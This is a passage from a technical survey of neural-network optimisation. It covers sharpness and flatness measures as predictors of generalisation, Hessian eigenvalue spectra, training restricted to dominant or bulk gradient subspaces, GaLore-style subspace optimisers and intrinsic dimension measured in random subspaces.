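One reply to Dinh and colleagues is to use adaptive sharpness, which limits the change to each weight in proportion to the weight's size. If each weight in the two-weight network can change by up to 10%, the output can rise from 1 to 1.21 at both (1, 1) and (10, 0.1), and the highest loss is 0.022 at both. In *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023) prove that adaptive sharpness stays the same under any rescaling of individual weights that preserves the function, including those in residual networks and vision transformers.

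Adaptive sharpness still depends on how confident a classifier is. Once a network classifies every training example correctly, multiplying its last layer by a constant above 1 lowers both the cross-entropy loss and the sharpness without changing any classification. Andriushchenko and colleagues therefore also measured sharpness after dividing the outputs by their spread.

Relative flatness is the curvature of a single layer multiplied by the squared size of its weights, and lower values mean a flatter minimum. For the second weight of the two-weight network, it is w₂² × w₁², which is 1 at every minimum.

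Another reply is that SGD is not equally likely to reach every rescaling. For example, GD with a learning rate of 0.1 cannot settle at (10, 0.1). Xu and colleagues repeated an experiment that used SGD to train deep linear networks from starting weights of very different sizes, and all the networks ended at the same sharpness. Ordinary sharpness might then be informative about the networks SGD produces, even though it is not very informative about arbitrary settings of the weights. This has to be tested on trained networks.

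### Thousands of convolutional networks

Jiang and colleagues trained 2,187 convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, one for each combination of seven settings with three values each. Repeats and a second dataset brought the total to more than 10,000. They stopped training every network at the same loss and compared over 40 measures with the generalisation gap, the difference between test and training error.

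The main statistic was Kendall's τ, the share of pairs of networks that two quantities rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. The best sharpness measure, which scaled perturbations to the size of each weight, had a τ of 0.484, so it ranked about 74% of pairs correctly. The size of the weights alone had a τ of 0.073.

Jiang and colleagues also calculated τ among networks that differed in only one setting. The table compares sharpness with a rule that ranks networks by the setting itself, for example by assuming that a higher learning rate is better.

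| Setting varied | τ for sharpness | τ for the setting itself |
|---|---|---|
| Batch size | 0.570 | 0.652 |
| Dropout | 0.148 | 0.969 |
| Learning rate | 0.762 | 0.733 |
| Depth | 0.824 | 0.909 |
| Optimiser | 0.297 | −0.055 |
| Weight decay | 0.741 | 0.735 |
| Width | 0.269 | 0.171 |

Sharpness had a positive correlation in every row, which is impressive for a single measure. But for learning rate and weight decay it was hardly more informative than the setting itself, and it largely failed to reflect the benefit of dropout.

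Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020), in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, objected that averages hide such failures. They tested 24 measures on more than 1.6 million pairs of experiments and judged each measure by its worst result. Every measure, including those based on sharpness, had at least one change of settings for which it always predicted the wrong direction of change in generalisation. A measure that fails this severe test can still be useful in a limited range of cases, but the results count against treating any of the 24 as a general explanation.

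### Transformers and fine-tuned models

Andriushchenko and colleagues extended the comparison to larger models. The networks in each group had the same architecture and training set, so they shared a loss landscape. A positive correlation in the table means that flatter networks tended to have lower test error.

| Networks | Correlation of adaptive sharpness with test error |
|---|---|
| 56 vision transformers trained on ImageNet | Close to zero or negative |
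| 72 CLIP image models, all but one fine-tuned on ImageNet | Little on ImageNet, negative on altered or unusual images |
| 50 BERT language models fine-tuned on sentence pairs | At most 0.04 |
| ResNets trained on CIFAR-10 (200 runs) | 0.30 and −0.36 in two comparisons |
| Vision transformers trained on CIFAR-10 (200 runs) | No strong positive correlation, and −0.68 in one comparison |

Similarity between the networks does not fully explain the lack of correlation, because test error ranged from 21.8% to 37.2% among the ImageNet transformers, and from 45% to 95% among the BERT models on one set of unusual sentences. Incomplete training does not fully explain it either, because the CIFAR-10 comparisons included only networks with at most 1% training error. The flattest networks were not reliably among the best, so the results also count against the weaker claim that flatness is sufficient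 for good generalisation.

Later results are mixed. *In Search of the Successful Interpolation* (2024) studied CLIP models made by interpolating between original and fine-tuned weights, and found that the sharpness of individual layers tracked generalisation but overall sharpness did not. *Rényi Sharpness* (2025) reports that a new measure, based on the entropy of the Hessian and unaffected by rescaling, correlates strongly with generalisation. This result would be more convincing if the measure also passed a worst-case test like that of Dziugaite and colleagues.

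The results may conflict partly because different tasks need different measures. Andriushchenko and colleagues illustrate this with diagonal linear networks, in which the coefficient of each input feature is a product of two weights. With suitable scaling, average adaptive sharpness is the sum of the absolute products and worst-case adaptive sharpness is the largest of them. For products of (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0.4, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4), the sums are 1 and 1.6, while the largest values are 1 and 0.4. The solution that uses one feature is therefore flatter by the first measure, and the one that uses all four is flatter by the second. Which solution generalises better depends on the data.

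### Learning rate and data as confounders

A correlation across networks can show that sharpness helps predict generalisation among networks like those tested, but not that making a network flatter would improve its generalisation, because a third factor may affect both sharpness and generalisation.

The learning rate could explain the correlation between flatness and generalisation, since it limits sharpness and can also affect test error. When networks are trained from scratch, a higher learning rate often improves generalisation, so flatter networks tend to generalise better. In fine-tuning, a high learning rate can damage useful features learned in pretraining. Among the CLIP models, those fine-tuned at higher rates were flatter but did worse on unusual images. Higher learning rates went with lower sharpness in both cases, but the correlation between sharpness and test error changed sign.

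Changes to the training data have a similar effect. Among the CIFAR-10 ResNets, Andriushchenko and colleagues found that sharpness correlated strongly with test error within groups that used the same data augmentation and image blending, but the correlation broke down when they combined the groups. Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, compared datasets and found that a leading PAC-Bayes measure took almost the same values for ResNet-50 on MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10, although the test errors were clearly different.

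Jiang and colleagues tried to separate sharpness from the training settings by holding up to two of them fixed. Whichever they fixed, knowing the networks' sharpness still removed at least 5.4% of the uncertainty about which of two networks generalised better. For comparison, the true generalisation gaps removed 5.0% when given a random error of about 5 percentage points. This suggests that sharpness carries some information of its own, but the other five settings could still vary.

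### Experiments on delayed generalisation

Some small networks fit their training data long before they generalise, a phenomenon called grokking. Researchers can use this delay to test whether flatness causes generalisation.

Han, Adilova and colleagues (2025), in *Flatness is Necessary, Neural Collapse is Not*, trained a two-layer transformer on modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. The relative flatness measure, which is lower for flatter minima, stayed high while the network memorised its examples and dropped sharply around the time it began to generalise. They then trained a ResNet on CIFAR-10 with a penalty that favoured sharp solutions. Validation accuracy stayed around 60%, compared with about 78% at best, and recovered when they removed the penalty. For a vision transformer trained on 100 classes of ImageNet, the corresponding accuracies were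 about 38% and 43%.

Han and colleagues conclude that relative flatness is necessary for generalisation, at least under certain assumptions about the data. The experiment shows that the penalty used to make networks sharp harms generalisation, but sharpness may not be the reason, because the penalty also conflicts with the cross-entropy loss and works well only while the network's predictions are uncertain. Relative flatness also depends on how confident the network is. Their theorem implies that, once the features of each class have gathered at a single point, the relative flatness measure can approach zero simply because the last layer's weights grow.

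In *Do Flatter Minima Drive Better Generalization?*, Harwani (2026) disputes their conclusion. He trained one- and two-layer transformers on modular addition with weight decay, SAM, both or neither, using five random seeds for each. Networks trained with SAM alone were much flatter but still only memorised the training data, while weight decay led to generalisation. Adding SAM to weight decay produced generalisation in as little as a quarter of the epochs. Each SAM step needs two gradients, so this reduces computation by at most about half.

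Harwani also constructed two ReLU networks that show why flatness might not be enough. The inputs are strings of d entries, each +1 or −1, and the correct answer is the product of the first two. The memorising network has one neuron for each training example and outputs zero for every other input. The generalising network needs only four neurons, one for each combination of the first two entries. In both networks, exactly one neuron responds to each training example, and the Hessian trace is

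r² + (d + 1)/r²,

where r sets the scale of the weights. With d = 10, r = 1 and 100 training examples, the trace is 12 for both. But the sum of squared weights is 9,200 for the memorising network and 16 for the generalising one, so weight decay strongly favours the second. The neurons in both networks have bias terms, the case in which *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization* found that flatness does not guarantee generalisation.

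### Theorems on flat minima

The most direct route from flatness to generalisation goes through the first layer. That layer multiplies the input by its weights, so a small change in the input has the same effect as some small change in the weights. If the network is insensitive to changes in its weights, its output must also vary slowly with the input. Chen, Recanatesi and Shea-Brown (2023), in *A simple connection from loss flatness to compressed neural representations*, build on an earlier proof that, for a perfect fit with squared error,

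average squared slope with respect to the input ≤ (‖W‖² / min ‖x‖²) × Hessian trace,

where W is the first layer's weight matrix and min ‖x‖ is the length of the shortest training input.

The factor in front of the trace can make this bound very loose. In the two-weight network with input 1, the squared slope is always 1, but the bound is 2 at (1, 1) and about 10,000 at (10, 0.1). Chen and colleagues suggest that variation in this factor helps explain the mixed correlations in experiments. They argue that flatness is more closely tied to how strongly a network compresses small differences between inputs than to how well it generalises.

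Miyagawa (2026), in *Symmetry-quotient Flatness and Generalization*, removes the effect of rescaling by treating all equivalent settings of the weights as a single point. He proves that if SGD is stable at a solution that fits the training data perfectly, the Hessian trace in this reduced space is at most 2B/η, where B is the batch size and η the learning rate. With η = 0.1, the limit is 20 for single examples and 2,560 for batches of 128. A low trace implies a smooth function, and a smooth function generalises if new inputs lie close enough to training inputs. This closeness is hard to achieve in high dimensions, because a grid with 100 points along each axis has 100 points in one dimension but 10²⁰ in ten.

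The strongest positive results concern two-layer ReLU networks with a single number as input. With squared error, flat solutions cannot overfit, because any network that fits noisy labels exactly must be sharp. Qiao and Wang proved that this fails for logistic loss, the two-class form of cross-entropy. They constructed networks that fit any set of n labels with outputs of size γ and a sharpness of at most order

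(n²γ + 1)e^(−γ).

For n = 100, this expression is about 4.5 when γ is 10 and 0.0004 when γ is 20. The curvature of logistic loss approaches zero as predictions become confident, so a network can be extremely flat and still confidently wrong about new data. Qiao and Wang also proved that flat solutions generalise well in the range of inputs where predictions remain uncertain, if the network already generalises to some extent.

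Flatness is a weak guarantee of generalisation when inputs have many dimensions, even for squared error. *Stable Minima of ReLU Neural Networks Suffer from the Curse of Dimensionality* (2025) shows that solutions flat enough for GD to be stable still generalise, but they need exponentially more examples as the input dimension grows. For solutions with small weights, the generalisation gap shrinks at least as fast as about n^(−1/4) in any dimension, where n is the number of examples, so 16 times as much data is enough to halve the bound. *Flatness and Generalization* points out that in some models all flat minima have small weights. In those models, small weights may explain the good generalisation as well as flatness does.

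## Hessian spectra and training restricted to steep or flat directions

Sharpness and the Hessian trace each reduce curvature to a single number. The full set of Hessian eigenvalues, called the spectrum, also shows how many directions are steep. Once researchers could identify the steep directions, they could restrict training to those directions or exclude them, and see which worked.

### Estimating a spectrum

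A network with a million parameters has a Hessian with a trillion entries, too many to decompose in practice. Multiplying the Hessian by a single vector costs only about as much as a few gradients. Ghorbani, Krishnan and Xiao (2019), in *An Investigation into Neural Net Optimization via Hessian Eigenvalue Density*, describe a method called stochastic Lanczos quadrature that needs nothing else:

1. Draw a random vector and multiply it by the Hessian.
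2. Subtract the parts of the result that lie along the vectors already used, scale the remainder to length 1, and multiply that by the Hessian.
3. After m rounds, arrange the coefficients in an m × m matrix, which is small enough to decompose. Its extreme eigenvalues approximate those of the Hessian, and its eigenvectors give weights that show roughly how the other eigenvalues are distributed.
4. Repeat from a few more random vectors and average.

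In classifiers, the Hessian nearly always has about one large eigenvalue per class, and almost all the others are near zero. Sagun and colleagues first described this pattern in 2016 and 2017, in networks that Lowell calls shallow, and Papyan later extended the measurements to deep ones. The gap between the large eigenvalues and the rest can be wide. When Lowell trained networks on the ten classes of CIFAR-10 with a learning rate of 0.0001, the ninth-largest eigenvalue reached at least 69% of the stability limit in every architecture, while the tenth never exceeded 25%.

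Language models are harder to measure because their attention code often doesn't support Hessian–vector products. *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale* (2026) approximates each product by the difference between two gradients computed at slightly shifted weights. The paper also analyses a numerical fault that matters for counting steep directions. As the vectors in step 2 gradually stop being perpendicular, the method produces duplicate "ghost" eigenvalues. *A Defense of the Quadratic Model* (2026) guards against this by checking each new vector against all the earlier ones. It computes spectra for both the raw Hessian and a preconditioned version, rescaled the way an optimiser rescales its steps. It is not obvious what the rule of one steep direction per class should mean for a language model, which predicts the next token from a vocabulary of tens of thousands, with some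 tokens thousands of times as common as others.

### Why so few eigenvalues are large

The chain rule splits the Hessian into two parts:

H = average of JᵀAJ + average of Σ_c (∂ℓ/∂f_c) ∇²f_c

Here ℓ is the loss on one example, f_c is the network's output for class c, J contains the derivatives of the outputs with respect to the parameters, and A is the curvature of the loss with respect to the outputs. The first term is the Gauss–Newton part. The second, the functional part, is the curvature of the outputs with respect to the parameters, weighted by how much the loss changes with each output. In the two-weight network, the Gauss–Newton part has w₂² and w₁² on its diagonal and w₁w₂ off the diagonal. The functional part has zeros on its diagonal and the error, w₁w₂ − 1, off the diagonal, so it vanishes at a perfect fit.

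Zakarin and Singh (2025), in *Accelerating Neural Network Training Along Sharp and Flat Directions*, compared the Gauss–Newton and functional parts of the Hessian in small networks by summing the squares of each part's entries. The Gauss–Newton part was much larger, and most of it lay in the dominant subspace. The functional part was poorly aligned with that subspace.

This doesn't explain why the number of large eigenvalues is close to the number of classes. With ten outputs, each example can add at most ten steep directions to the Gauss–Newton part, so 50,000 examples could add up to 500,000. The number stays small only if examples of the same class have similar slopes J, so that they contribute to the same directions.

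Gur-Ari and colleagues solved an extreme case, a linear classifier with two classes. All examples of a class are identical, and the two input vectors are perpendicular. With d input features, the classifier has 2d weights, but the loss depends on only two combinations of them, the margins by which it classifies the two vectors. The Hessian therefore has two positive eigenvalues and 2d − 2 zeros, and the gradient always lies in the two steep directions. Adding a little variation within each class makes the zero eigenvalues small but nonzero, like the bulk of a real spectrum.

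With ten classes, the same kind of calculation gives ninety positive eigenvalues. If the classifier assigns nearly all the probability to the right class and splits the rest evenly among the nine wrong ones, ten of these eigenvalues are about ten times as large as the other eighty. Each of the ten corresponds to raising one class's score against all the others, while the eighty correspond to shifting probability among the wrong classes. Papyan also reported a hierarchy among the large eigenvalues of deep networks, so "one steep direction per class" describes only its top level.

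### Counting with a cutoff

When a clear gap separates the large Hessian eigenvalues from the rest, one can count the steep directions by eye. MacKay's count, the sum of λ/(λ + α) over all eigenvalues, works without a gap, but one must choose the cutoff α. Maddox and colleagues applied this count to deep networks.

The formula comes from adding a penalty on large weights. Suppose that along one direction the data alone would set the weight to a, with curvature λ. With the penalty, the loss along that direction is ½λ(x − a)² + ½αx², which is smallest at x = aλ/(λ + α). The penalty therefore leaves a fraction λ/(λ + α) of a, and the sum of these fractions over all directions counts how many directions the data determine.

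The answer can depend greatly on α. The table uses an invented spectrum for a million parameters, with 10 eigenvalues of 100, 990 of 0.1 and 999,000 of 0.00001.

| α | From the 10 largest | From the next 990 | From the other 999,000 | Effective dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.1 | 9.8 | 1.0 | 20 |
| 1 | 9.9 | 90 | 10 | 110 |
| 0.01 | 10 | 900 | 998 | 1,908 |
| 0.0001 | 10 | 989 | 90,818 | 91,817 |

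Each of the flattest directions adds almost nothing to the effective dimension, but there are so many that together they dominate it once α is small. If the eigenvalues come from a loss summed over examples instead of averaged, ten times as much data has the same effect as dividing α by ten. The effective dimension also changes when the weights are rescaled. With α = 10, it is 0.17 at the minimum (1, 1) of the two-weight network and 0.91 at the equivalent minimum (10, 0.1). A value for this kind of effective dimension therefore means little without α and the scale of the weights.

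### Gradients in the dominant subspace

Gur-Ari and colleagues claimed that networks learn in their few steep directions, which doesn't follow just from having such directions. They trained networks with SGD and regularly computed the gradient and Hessian on the whole training set. Early in training, the gradient moved into the dominant subspace, which the steep directions span. This happened in a fully connected network on MNIST, and in a convolutional network and a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

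Finding eigenvectors takes a lot of computation, so for a wider survey they instead measured the cosine of the angle between the gradient g and the product Hg. When g is replaced by a random vector, this cosine is typically about 0.87 if the vector is in the dominant subspace and near zero if it is drawn from the full space. Their averages ran from 0.86 to 0.99 across changes of learning rate, batch size and optimiser. The lowest values, 0.86, came from networks trained on random labels, so the alignment can occur even when a network learns nothing it could apply to new data.

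The subspace was also fairly stable. After about 100 steps, the span of the top ten eigenvectors overlapped heavily with its later versions, even though individual eigenvectors sometimes rotated quickly within it. The span of the next ten did not persist. In tests of different subspace sizes, stability began to fall just beyond nine dimensions, one fewer than the number of classes.

From this they argued that descent may happen mostly in a tiny subspace. To first order, a step of −ηg changes the loss by −η‖g‖², so if nearly all of g lies in the dominant subspace, a step using only that part of g should lower the loss nearly as much. They stated that this argument requires the linear approximation to hold.

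### Training in one subspace at a time

Song and colleagues tested the argument by training three small networks with the restricted steps: a three-layer fully connected network on 5,000 MNIST images, a three-layer convolutional network on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, and a two-layer transformer on two-class classification of 1,000 SST2 sentences. All three used squared-error loss and a batch size of 50. The learning rate was 0.01 for the fully connected network and 0.001 for the other two.

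They measured alignment as the length of the gradient's dominant part divided by the length of the whole gradient. Training began with ordinary SGD. Once a moving average of the alignment passed 0.95, they continued in one of two ways:

- Dom-SGD keeps only the part of each update in the dominant subspace.
- Bulk-SGD keeps only the part in the bulk subspace.

Both recompute the subspace throughout training. At an alignment of 0.95, the dominant part of the gradient is 95% as long as the whole gradient and accounts for about 90% of its squared length. The bulk part is then 31% as long as the whole gradient. The alignment often stayed near 1, making the bulk part smaller still.

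Bulk-SGD trained about as fast as ordinary SGD, while Dom-SGD stopped reducing the loss and, over a long run, slowly raised it. The switch came when training accuracy was only about 53% for the convolutional network and 69% for the transformer, so both still had much room to improve. Test accuracy followed the same pattern on the full MNIST training set. Dom-SGD also failed with cross-entropy loss, and with VGG11 and an eight-layer ResNet. Those experiments compared only Dom-SGD with SGD, so the evidence that the dominant part doesn't help training covers more cases than the evidence that training works without it.

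Lowell had found something similar in 2022 with full-batch descent. At points where a network had reached the edge of stability, he took one step along either the top part of the gradient or the rest (the bulk), and recomputed the loss. For an AlexNet with a learning rate of 0.001, the top step raised the loss by 0.0064 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.0133, and the bulk step lowered it by 0.0014, with a standard deviation of 0.0007. At a learning rate of 0.0001, though, the top steps lowered the AlexNet's loss by 0.0012 on average, more than the bulk steps did, but the results varied widely.

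Noise in SGD makes the gradient point in this unproductive direction. When Song and colleagues switched the MNIST network from SGD to full-batch GD after 20,000 steps, the gradient's alignment with the steep directions dropped almost at once to near zero. Switching from GD to SGD restored it just as sharply. Smaller batches increased the alignment, as did adding random noise to GD. Despite the difference in gradient direction, GD and SGD followed nearly the same path through parameter space.

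The gradient of full-batch GD also aligns with the steep directions at the edge of stability, so noise isn't the only possible cause of this alignment. Restricting GD to the dominant subspace again stopped training progress.

### Noise in a steep valley

A loss with two parameters reproduces most of this. Song and colleagues took

L(x, y) = ½(1000x² + y²),

which is a thousand times as curved along x as along y. SGD sees one of two batch losses at random, L + 100xy or L − 100xy, which average to L. The learning rate is 0.0001 and training starts at (1, 1).

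Full-batch GD multiplies x by 0.9 and y by 0.9999 at each step. After 100 steps, x is about 0.00003 and y is still 0.99. From then on the gradient points almost exactly along y, and y takes about 6,900 steps to halve.

With SGD, each step instead gives

new x = 0.9x ± 0.01y,

with a random sign. The noise keeps x from settling at zero. Its variance stops changing when it equals 0.81 times itself plus 0.0001y², which puts the typical size of x at about 0.023y. That is a small displacement, but the curvature multiplies it by 1,000, so the gradient is about 23y along x and only y along y. Its alignment with the steep direction is 0.999. Meanwhile y shrinks at the same rate as before, and the loss can fall in the long run only as y does. If SGD gives way to GD, x loses a tenth of its size at every step and the alignment falls to 0.1 within about 50 steps.

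In this model, a step confined to x does not lower the loss on average, contrary to the first-order argument. The first-order decrease is η × (23y)², or about 0.053y², which is 7% of the average loss, but the batch noise in the same step raises the loss by the same amount on average through the steep curvature. Dom-SGD would keep x jittering around zero and leave y where it was.

Bulk-SGD works less well in the toy model than in the networks. It would freeze x, so the part of the loss due to x, about a third on average, would remain however small y became. In a real network, the steep directions can turn as the weights move, which may be why Bulk-SGD didn't stall.

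Deng, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Suspicious Alignment of SGD*, worked out how this depends on the learning rate for quadratic losses with many parameters. A step restricted to a set of eigenvectors lowers the expected loss only if

η < 2 Σ λ²c² / Σ (λ³c² + λκ²),

where the sums run over those eigenvectors, c is the displacement along each and κ² is the variance of the gradient noise along it. (The paper's summary prints λ⁴ in place of λ³, but the calculation for a quadratic loss gives λ³.) In the toy model with x at its typical size, the limit is 0.0001 for steps along x, exactly the learning rate in use, and about 0.32 for steps along y. Between those two values, a dominant step raises the loss on average and a bulk step lowers it.

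They also derived a critical learning rate for the alignment. Low alignment tends to rise when the learning rate is above this value and to fall when the rate is below it. Very high alignment tends to fall at any learning rate, so alignment hovers just below 1 when the gap in curvature is large. A run that starts far from the minimum first loses alignment and later regains it. In the toy model, lowering the learning rate to 0.0000001 makes the noise in x so small that the typical alignment is only 0.58.

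The analysis assumes that the curvature never changes, and its proofs let the number of steep directions grow in proportion to the number of parameters. Real networks don't meet these assumptions, and classifiers have around ten steep directions among millions. The analysis explains how noise and step size can produce the result, but it can't predict how strong the effect will be in a given network.

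### Why the steep component still matters

If the dominant part of each update contributes mostly noise, leaving it out might allow larger steps. Zakarin and Singh tested this by training with Bulk-SGD from the first step and updating the subspace every ten steps. The table gives test accuracies on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images with ten directions removed. The ranges cover different amounts of data used to estimate the Hessian.

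| Network | Learning rate | SGD | Bulk-SGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 0.01 | 39.67% | 38.55–38.98% |
| Fully connected | 0.1 | 40.84% | 29.74–40.02% |
| Convolutional | 0.001 | 41.98% | 42.28–42.43% |
| Convolutional | 0.01 | 54.83% | 53.52–53.88% |

At low learning rates, Bulk-SGD performed nearly the same as SGD. At a learning rate of 0.1, some Bulk-SGD runs of the fully connected network became unstable, and removing twenty directions instead of ten reduced its accuracy to between 19.92% and 32.52%. Zakarin and Singh attributed the instability to sharpness. The top eigenvalues rose and then levelled off under SGD, but under Bulk-SGD they kept rising, and the gradient grew with them until training diverged.

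This fits the self-stabilisation that Damian and colleagues described, in which only oscillations along the steepest direction hold the sharpness down. Song and colleagues had found that Dom-SGD lowered the sharpness, that Bulk-SGD raised it faster than ordinary SGD, and that full-batch bulk training pushed it past 2/η.

The steep directions also help reduce the loss early in training. When Zakarin and Singh switched to Dom-SGD after only 30 steps on MNIST, the loss kept falling until about step 50, and Bulk-SGD reduced it more slowly in this phase. Later, switching to Bulk-SGD and raising the learning rate made the loss fall faster than with SGD at the same rate, until the instability set in. They then scaled the two parts of the update separately. More weight on the bulk part gave lower training loss, but the best test accuracies came with relatively more weight on the dominant part. This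 result came from one small dataset, and some runs that favoured the bulk also had good test accuracy.

Ordinary optimisers already favour the bulk to some degree. With momentum, steps that alternate in sign along a steep direction partly cancel, while steady steps along a flat one add up. Song and colleagues measured this effect by computing an effective learning rate for each subspace. In full-batch training of the MNIST network at a nominal rate of 0.01, momentum raised the effective rate in the bulk to 0.1005 and cut it in the dominant subspace to 0.0012. For the transformer trained by Adam with momentum, the effective rates were 2.66 in the bulk and 0.0004 in the dominant subspace. Faster training was associated with a higher effective rate in the bulk.

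*Understanding Gradient Descent through the Training Jacobian* (2024) uses "bulk" in a different sense, because it sorts directions by how changes to the initial weights affect the final ones. Training confined to that bulk made no progress. This doesn't contradict Song and colleagues, because the two subspaces are different.

### Optimisers that follow a gradient subspace

GaLore, an optimiser from 2024, uses the idea that gradients occupy a small subspace to save memory when training large language models. Adam stores two running averages for every parameter, one of the gradient and one of its square. GaLore keeps these averages only in a small subspace. Every T steps, it uses a singular value decomposition to find the r directions that capture most of each weight matrix's current gradient, and it runs Adam within them. For a matrix with 2,048 rows and columns and r = 128, this cuts the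 stored numbers from about 8.4 million to 0.8 million, including the directions themselves.

These directions come from one layer's gradient, not from the Hessian, but the justification is similar. *Geometrically Principled Randomized Optimization for Efficient LLM Training* (2025) cites Gur-Ari and colleagues, among others, for this idea and notes that the decomposition is sensitive to noise. *SubTrack++* (2025) assumes that the gradient subspace is small but drifts, so it tries to track the subspace.

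In *No Subspace to Track*, Thomas (2026) tested whether there is a stable subspace to follow by splitting a batch in half and computing the top 128 directions separately from each half, with the weights unchanged. In Pythia-160M, a small open language model, the distance between the two subspaces was 0.725 of the largest possible value, compared with 0.742 for subspaces computed a full refresh interval apart. Most of the apparent drift was therefore present without any training between the two measurements. Only about 39 of the 128 directions were reproducible across the two halves.

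The directions are unstable because of the shape of the gradient's spectrum. At most about 20 directions hold half of the gradient's squared size, and after them the singular values decline smoothly. Around the 128th, each is only about 0.5% larger than the next, so a small change in the data can reorder them. Larger batches help less than expected. Averaging 64 gradients should shrink pure noise eightfold, but it shrank the tail of the spectrum only about threefold. Thomas concludes that the tail is mostly real signal spread over a great many directions. The unstable directions therefore carry information, but no particular set of 128 stands out.

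The pattern held in ten language models with up to 8 billion parameters, and more weakly in a vision transformer. Within the Pythia family, the reproducible core shrank from about 50 directions at 70 million parameters to 21 at 6.9 billion. All these models were trained with ordinary Adam, so GaLore didn't cause the instability.

If the directions change almost completely at each refresh, Adam's running averages no longer match the current ones. Thomas compared remedies on a model with 1 billion parameters by measuring perplexity, a measure of prediction error (lower is better). Plain GaLore reached 22.07, and shortening the memory of the squared-gradient average lowered this to 19.28. LDAdam, an optimiser that converts the stored averages to the new directions, reached 18.73, or 16.92 with the shorter memory. LDAdam also feeds back the part of the gradient that the projection discards, so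 the conversion may not account for all of the improvement. In a separate experiment, steadying the subspace by averaging it over as many as 10,000 steps did not improve perplexity.

Thomas attributes GaLore's success to the share of the squared gradient it keeps, about 70% in the 1-billion-parameter model, a share that hardly depends on which tail directions it picks. This can't be the whole explanation, because Dom-SGD kept about 90% or more and made no progress. GaLore's constant changes of direction may help, because over many refreshes its updates can reach directions that any one subspace would leave out. Studies disagree on whether purely random subspaces, which should share this advantage, train as well. The size of a gradient component is a poor measure of its usefulness, at least in the networks where researchers have separated the two. In those networks, the loss is most sensitive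 along a few steep directions, but most of the learning takes place in the others.

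## Training in small random subspaces

SGD can often still learn when confined to a few hundred randomly chosen directions, although it fails to learn when confined to a network's ten or so steepest directions. The number of random directions that training needs is called the intrinsic dimension. Researchers first measured it in small networks trained from scratch and later in pretrained language models, where it can be very low.

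### The method and a toy case

Li and colleagues write the D weights of a network as

θ = θ₀ + Pz,

where θ₀ is an ordinary random starting point, P is a random matrix with D rows and d columns, and z is a list of d numbers. Training changes only z, which starts at zero, so the network begins from its usual initial weights. They repeat this with larger and larger d until the network reaches 90% of the performance of normal training. The 90% is a convention. The dimension needed to match a well-tuned network exactly varied widely and sometimes came close to D.

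Their toy case has 1,000 parameters in ten groups of 100. The loss is zero when the first group sums to 1, the second to 2, and so on up to 10. These ten constraints leave 990 directions in which a solution can move without raising the loss. Within a random subspace, each sum changes linearly with z, so reaching zero loss means solving ten linear equations in d unknowns. These equations almost surely have no solution when d is 9, but they have one when d is 10. The intrinsic dimension is therefore 10, which here equals the number of steep directions in the Hessian.

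The same reasoning applies to any flat set of solutions. A random d-dimensional plane meets the set if d is at least the number of constraints, just as a random line in three dimensions will meet a given plane but miss a given line. Real solution sets are curved, so a random plane can miss them even when d is large enough for the flat case. For example, the two-weight network has one constraint, w₁w₂ = 1, but only about 55% of the straight lines through (0.5, 0.5) cross either branch of that curve.

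### Measurements from 2018

| Task | Network | Parameters | Intrinsic dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Fully connected | 199,210 | 750 |
| MNIST | LeNet | 44,426 | 290 |
| MNIST, pixels shuffled | Fully connected | 199,210 | 750 |
| MNIST, pixels shuffled | LeNet | 44,426 | 1,400 |
| MNIST, random labels | Fully connected | 959,610 | 190,000 |
| CIFAR-10 | Fully connected | 656,810 | 9,000 |
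| CIFAR-10 | LeNet | 62,006 | 2,900 |
| ImageNet | SqueezeNet | 1,248,424 | Over 500,000 |
| Balancing a pole | Fully connected | 562 | 4 |
| Making a simulated humanoid walk | Fully connected | 166,673 | 700 |
| Playing Pong from the screen | Convolutional | 1,005,974 | 6,000 |

The rows for shuffled versions of MNIST are the most informative. Shuffling the pixels in the same way for every image makes no difference to a fully connected network, whose structure doesn't depend on which pixels are neighbours, but it removes the advantage of LeNet's local filters. With random labels, a large network has to memorise 50,000 answers and needs about 190,000 trained numbers, or 3.8 per answer. The same network needs only about 750 for the true labels, so intrinsic dimension distinguishes learning from memorising.

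The CIFAR-10 figures are for a validation accuracy of only about 50%. For ImageNet, Li and colleagues never found a reliable figure, and established only that the required dimension exceeded 40% of the number of parameters. They also trained 1,000 small fully connected networks on MNIST to see whether a conventional network with a few hundred weights would do as well as training in a random subspace. The networks that did as well generally needed more parameters. The gap was smaller for convolutional networks.

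### Starting point and target loss

Larsen, Fort and colleagues (2021) showed in *How many degrees of freedom do we need to train deep networks* that intrinsic dimension depends on where training starts and how low the loss has to go, as well as on the set of solutions. The toy case suggests that only the set of solutions matters. They trained small convolutional networks in random subspaces many times and found a sharp threshold dimension, below which almost every run missed the target loss and above which almost every run reached it.

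Their explanation uses Gordon's escape theorem, from high-dimensional geometry. Seen from the starting point, the region of low loss covers part of the sphere of directions, and a random subspace hits the region if it is large enough to meet that part. They compare this to looking into the night sky in a random direction, where the chance of seeing the moon grows as one gets closer to it. In the two-weight network, the share of lines that meet the curve of minima rises from 55% when the starting point is (0.5, 0.5) to 74% at (0.9, 0.9) and 91% at (0.99, 0.99).

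For a quadratic loss, their result gives a rough upper bound on the threshold. If R is the distance from the start to the minimum, ε the target loss and λ the Hessian eigenvalues, some rearranging turns the bound into

sum over all eigenvalues of λ/(λ + 2ε/R²).

This is MacKay's count of steep directions with a cutoff of 2ε/R². A lower target or a more distant start lowers the cutoff, so directions of moderate curvature also count. This may partly explain why a network with ten very steep directions needs hundreds of random directions, although the loss of a real network is far from quadratic over the distance that training covers.

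Larsen and colleagues confirmed the effect of the starting point by training all the weights for up to 16 steps before switching to a random subspace. At high target accuracies, longer initial training reduced the number of dimensions the subspace needed. They also built subspaces from the main directions of a complete training run, and found that 20 to 60 dimensions were then enough for full accuracy. The intrinsic dimension is therefore the number of directions needed when they are chosen at random, which is larger than the smallest number that could work.

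### Fine-tuning in a few hundred dimensions

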